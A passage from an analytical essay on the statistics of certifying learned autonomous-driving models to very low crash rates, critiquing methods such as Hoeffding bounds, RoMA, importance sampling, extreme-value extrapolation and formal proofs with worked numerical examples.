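A model that fails at exactly the limit of 1 in 10 million runs has a more than one-in-three chance of completing 10 million runs without a failure, so the certifier cannot accept a model on the strength of such a record. The certifier can conclude only that the true rate is below 3 in 10 million, which is three times the limit.

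Myers and Saigol give a probability of 0.18 for two crashes, but that is the chance of exactly two. A certifier deciding whether to reject the model needs the chance of two or more, which is 0.26. Three crashes are also inconclusive, so the undecided range is 0 to 3 and the certifier can reject the model only at four or more. The certifier would fail to reject a model three times as dangerous as the limit about 65% of the time.

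Prior knowledge can support a stronger conclusion from a clean record. Suppose the certifier is 90% sure that the model practically never crashes in this way, and allows a 10% chance that its rate is 1 in 10 million or worse. Ten million clean runs would reduce that 10% to 4% or less. If the certifier had instead given each possibility a 50% chance, the same runs could leave as much as a 27% chance of the higher rate.

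Zhao and colleagues describe a more careful version, called conservative Bayesian inference, which uses only partial prior knowledge and takes the most pessimistic result consistent with it. They say that testing alone cannot demonstrate extremely high reliability, but that finding suitable prior knowledge for automated vehicles is still an open problem. It is hard to see how to justify a figure of 90% for a learned driving model.

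### One in a billion and Hoeffding's inequality

Levy and Perl write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample needed to certify a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The inequality covers the average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by a margin t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). For an allowed error α, this gives:

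n = ln(1/α) / 2t²

With α at 1% and t at one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The exact binomial bound needs only 4.6 billion clean results. A camera recording 30 images a second would produce 4.6 billion images in about five years, and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ in about 2.4 billion years. (Successive images are not independent, so even the five years is too short.)

The gap is so large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any quantity between 0 and 1, including the result of a coin toss. A coin toss has a variance of 0.25, while a one-in-a-billion failure has a variance of about one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. No model could pass at this limit, because even if the network never made a mistake, a million images would leave a margin of 0.15%, which is 1.5 million times the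 limit.

Their measurement method, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), can estimate the rate of a rare failure without observing one. It is the image test described earlier, which fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the network's scores for wrong answers on randomly altered images. Suppose 1,000 altered images of a pedestrian give scores that average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the network misses the pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average. A normal distribution exceeds it about once in a billion times, so RoMA would report that failure rate even though the network missed the pedestrian in none of the 1,000 images.

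The estimate depends on a part of the curve that has no data. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores is usually a little over three standard deviations above the average, or about 0.36 here. RoMA checks the fit with the Anderson-Darling test, but no test can check the curve's shape between 0.36 and 0.50 without scores in that range. The estimate is also sensitive to small errors. If the true standard deviation were 0.055, the rate would be about 25 times higher.

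Levy and Perl recognise that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which can lead to certifying an unsafe system. Suppose one altered image in 10,000 has glare directly over the pedestrian, and the network always misses the pedestrian in those images. A sample of 1,000 images has a 90% chance of containing none of them, and the fitted failure rate would then be 100,000 times too low.

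The reported checks on RoMA are encouraging but concern much larger probabilities. On 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, its results were within 1% of an exact calculation and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. In another check, on a language model whose input contained random typing errors, the scores failed the normality test, but the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true robustness, which was about 94%. That error is harmless at 94%, but it is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion.

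### Testing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling is a way to see more failures without changing the rate that the test is meant to estimate. The tester runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on the road, then gives each result a weight to correct for this:

estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of the weights of the failed runs

weight of a run = P(x) / q(x)

P(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road, and q(x) is its probability in the test. Here is an invented example with 2,000 cut-ins:

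| | Mild cut-ins | Harsh cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the road | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Share in the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 1.998 | 0.002 |
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 0 | 20 |

The estimated rate is 20 × 0.002 / 2,000, or 1 in 50,000. With cut-ins in their natural proportions, the tester would need about a million runs to see 20 failures.

But one failure among the mild cut-ins would raise the estimate from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Without any such failure, 1,000 runs still show only that the model fails in fewer than 0.3% of mild cut-ins, a limit 150 times the estimated overall rate. The low estimate is therefore reliable only if the certifier has other grounds to believe that mild cut-ins are safe.

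That belief is risky for a learned driving model, which may fail in situations that people find easy. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

#### Importance sampling in whole traffic

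Liu and colleagues apply the method to continuous simulated traffic:

1. They build the traffic from recordings of human driving. Simulated drivers sometimes overlook one of their six nearest neighbours, and the researchers adjust how often this happens until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.
2. At each moment, they consider what each nearby vehicle might do. For each action, they multiply its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash with the vehicle under test.
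3. They select the vehicle with the highest total and make its dangerous actions more frequent. All other vehicles behave naturally.
4. They multiply the ratios of natural to altered probability over the whole run to get its weight.

The multiplication in the last step can make the weights extremely uneven. If a probability changes by a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1 at each of 100 moments, a run's weight can be anywhere from about 0.00003 to 14,000, and a few heavily weighted runs can determine the result. Changing only one vehicle, and only at critical moments, limits this unevenness.

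Liu and colleagues calculate the chance of a crash in step 2 using a model of human driving in place of the vehicle under test. If a learned driving model fails where a human would not, the search does not concentrate on those cases. When such a failure does occur, it may carry a high weight, and the estimate can jump, as it did with the mild cut-in.

The formula printed for the altered behaviour also needs correcting. Its probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1, and it leaves out the natural behaviour that the text says it includes. This may only be a printing error, since the method comes from an earlier paper, but a certifier would need the right formula to check the weights. Leaving out natural behaviour would be a serious fault in a real test, because actions that the human model rated harmless would never occur, and no weighting could correct for the crashes missed as a result.

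In a companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They estimated that it crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of average human drivers, and found several kinds of unsafe situation they had not known about. At that rate, ordinary simulated driving would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works when crashes are rare.

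In *Foundation Models for Rapid Autonomy Validation*, Zoox's engineers select test scenes from recorded drives instead. They train a neural network to fill in hidden parts of recorded traffic scenes, then use what it has learned to group similar scenes and predict which will end in a collision when replayed in simulation. The tester takes more scenes from difficult groups, but some from every group, and weights the results by how common each group is. The test therefore reflects traffic that the company's cars have met. However, the difficulty scores come from collisions by earlier software versions, so a retrained model may fail in scenes rated as easy.

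### Counting near-misses instead

Counting short safety margins, as Myers and Saigol suggest, can replace counting crashes only if the certifier knows how often a short margin leads to a crash. At the motorway merge, the severe-crash limit allowed at most one severe crash in 200,000 short margins. To show this by testing, the developer would need 600,000 short margins without a severe crash, by the rule of three. If 1% of merges have a short margin, that takes 60 million merges. Testing the severe-crash limit of 1 in 20 million merges directly takes the same number, so counting short margins doesn't reduce the testing needed unless the developer can get the ratio of severe crashes to short margins from somewhere else. Human crash records are a poor source, as discussed earlier, and an older version of the model may have had a different ratio.

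Near-misses can even fall while crashes rise. Liu and colleagues point out that overcautious driving can cause other vehicles to rear-end the car. A model retrained to brake earlier and harder might leave larger gaps in front but be hit from behind more often. Near-miss counts are still useful for comparing two versions of a model and finding weaknesses early, but they cannot replace a limit on crashes.

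Myers and Saigol also suggest pairing the driving software with a checker, a simpler program that enforces a few rules engineers can verify. This could suit a learned driving model because engineers would not have to verify the network itself. But the checker still needs the positions of other road users, and if it relies on the model's own detections, it will not stop the car from hitting a pedestrian the model has failed to detect.

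### Extrapolating from near-misses to crashes

Extreme-value methods use both the number of near-misses and how close each one came to a crash. Engineers use the same approach to estimate the height of a once-in-1,000-years flood from a few decades of river levels. It relies on the fact that, for most common distributions, the values beyond a high enough threshold nearly follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution.

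Suppose a developer runs 100,000 merges and records the smallest gap in each. In 1,000 of them, the gap is under 1 m, and these fall short of 1 m by 10 cm on average. A crash means falling short by the full metre. The fitted curve gives the chance of falling short by more than y metres as:

0.01 × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The 0.01 is the share of merges with a gap under 1 m. The spread σ is about 0.1 m, and ξ describes how quickly the curve falls off. With 1,000 near-misses, the developer can estimate ξ only to within about 0.06 either way. If the best estimate is zero, where the formula becomes 0.01 × e^(−y/σ), the results for a shortfall of 1 m are:

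| Value of ξ | Estimated crash rate, with σ held at 0.1 m |
|---|---|
| −0.06 | 1 in 430 million |
| 0 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 0.06 | 1 in 250,000 |

The data are compatible with crash rates that differ by a factor of about 1,700, so the developer cannot tell whether the model meets a limit of 1 in 20 million. Recording more near-misses would narrow the range only slowly, because halving the uncertainty in ξ takes four times as many. RoMA avoids such a wide range only by assuming the shape of the curve in advance.

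The method also works only if crashes are more extreme versions of the near-misses. This is reasonable for a model that slightly misjudges distances. It is not for a model that usually leaves a gap of 5 m but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at all, because those crashes can occur without any near-misses at progressively smaller gaps. Crashes from missed detections may matter more for a learned driving model, so an extreme-value estimate should be treated as covering only errors of judgement.

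### Assuming that neighbours of a passed case also pass

Liu and colleagues' Part I also includes a test modelled on a human driving test. It checks separate skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who crosses the road. If the vehicle avoids a collision in every test case for a skill, the researchers count it as having that skill and claim that it would avoid a collision in a stated proportion of all such situations.

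The test defines a cut-in by the distance and speed difference between the two vehicles when the other car begins to move over. The possible combinations fall into five levels of risk, according to how hard the tested vehicle must brake. The test leaves out trivial cases, which require almost no response, and infeasible ones, where nobody could avoid a crash. It samples the high-risk region more densely than the low-risk one.

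The claim about untested situations depends on an assumption about neighbours. If the vehicle passes one case, Liu and colleagues assume that it will probably pass any case within a certain distance, and they make that distance smaller for riskier cases. Their confidence formula then subtracts the average chance of a hidden failure in the area covered by the passed cases:

confidence = 1 − average chance of a hidden failure

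In the cut-in example, though, they set the probability of no hidden failure around a passed case to 1. The formula then gives 100% confidence for the area around the passed cases, whether there is one or 50. The confidence comes from the assumption, and the test determines only how large an area that confidence covers. Fifty cases drawn at random from the same source, with no failures, would show only that the true failure rate is below 5.8%.

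The assumption is doubtful for learned driving models. The four models compared earlier sometimes failed a case after passing a harder one, and repeated runs of the same scene could end in different verdicts. Weng and colleagues note more generally that testing a situation once may not be enough, because the tester does not control everything that affects the outcome.

The assumption about neighbouring cases matters only when a vehicle passes. Autoware.Universe had 6 of the 14 skills tested in Part II, and its failures in the other eight are informative whatever happens in neighbouring cases. The test is therefore a useful first examination that can reject a weak model early, but a pass should not count as evidence of a very low failure rate.

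### Proving what happens between test cases

Ghalan and colleagues replaced the assumption about neighbours with a mathematical proof. They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph from camera images, two on a highway and two on an arterial road. For each road, one network learned only from images of clear conditions, and the other also learned from images of fog, night and low sun.

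At points along each road, they recorded a clear image and an image of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined every blend of the two:

blended image = clear image + s × (disturbed image − clear image)

The strength s runs from 0 to 1. A program uses the network's weights to calculate limits that the network's steering cannot exceed for any strength in a given range. Wide ranges give loose limits, so the researchers divided the strengths into 16 smaller ranges at each point. They averaged the steering change along the road and compared the average with the constant steering error that would use up the car's 67 cm of spare lane width in 1.85 seconds.

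The arterial road had 133 such points. Testing ten strengths at each would mean trying 10¹³³ combinations. The proof takes a few minutes on one graphics processor and also covers the strengths in between.

Excluding the clear condition, where the comparison is meaningless, there were 12 combinations of network, road and condition. The proof and the simulated drives agreed on ten, including all six on the highway, although the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds from highway drives. The two disagreements were on the arterial road, where the network drove safely in fog and at night but the program could not certify it. The researchers found ways of varying the strength of the fog or darkness along the road that pushed the average steering error to about 1.2 times the tolerance. Real fog or darkness is unlikely to vary in exactly that way, so these refusals may be overcautious.

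The network trained only in clear conditions gave more surprising results on the arterial road. Its average steering error was 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, which looks safe, but at intermediate strengths it reached 1.01 and 1.87 times the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the network failed at strengths between the test cases, and they note that the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

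That conclusion goes too far. The laps were at full strength, where the calculated error was within the tolerance, so an error at an intermediate strength can't explain why the car left its lane. The laps do show that the average steering error can look acceptable when the car is about to leave the road. Nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths, and the researchers say these need their own tests.

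A blend of a clear and a foggy image may also differ from real light fog. The researchers had earlier tried a mathematical model of fog that looked fairly realistic, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because blending two fixed images cannot reproduce its random streaks.

A valid proof rules out even rare failures within the set of conditions it covers, but that set is narrow. The largest network here had about 100,000 neurons, and it only steered, with no other traffic. The certifier also needs access to the network's weights, which a manufacturer may not want to share. For now, such proofs can best support a test by ruling out failures in a specific condition, such as fog up to a stated density on a particular road, provided the developer also shows that the mathematical set matches the real condition.

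### Situations nobody listed, and traffic that changes

All these methods start from a description of what can happen, such as a scenario catalogue, a collection of recorded drives or simulated traffic. If a catalogue has no horse on the motorway, even 30 million runs without a failure don't show how the model would respond to one. Simulated traffic can produce combinations that nobody planned, as Liu and colleagues found, but only from the road users and behaviour that somebody built into it.

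A developer can at least estimate how much is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a simple rule for this: the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose 200,000 recorded encounters include 40 kinds that appear only once. About one encounter in 5,000 will then be of a kind not yet seen. (The answer depends on how finely the developer distinguishes between kinds.)

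At 90 encounters an hour, as in the earlier mixture of scenarios, a vehicle would meet an unlisted kind about every 55 hours. The earlier risk budget reserved 20% for everything not listed, or one severe crash per 50 million hours. To stay within that share, the model could have at most one severe crash in about 900,000 unlisted encounters. Nobody can test this in advance because the encounters haven't been described.

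Traffic also changes after approval. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and say that existing methods for dealing with such changes need adapting to automated vehicles. Even a rare new hazard can push the failure rate far above a very low limit. Suppose a new kind of electric scooter becomes popular, appears in one encounter in 10,000, and the model hits one in ten of those it meets. This adds 1 failure per 100,000 encounters, which is 100 times a limit of 1 in 10 million. The original test result would still be correct for the traffic it sampled, but it would no longer show that the model meets the limit.

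Such a change can take a long time to detect, even with a large fleet. The earlier fleet of 100,000 cars drives 30 million hours a year, so at a limit of one severe crash in 10 million hours it would average three severe crashes a year. The authority would need to see at least seven in a year to conclude at the 5% level that the rate had risen. If the true rate doubled, the fleet would have seven or more severe crashes in a year only about 39% of the time.
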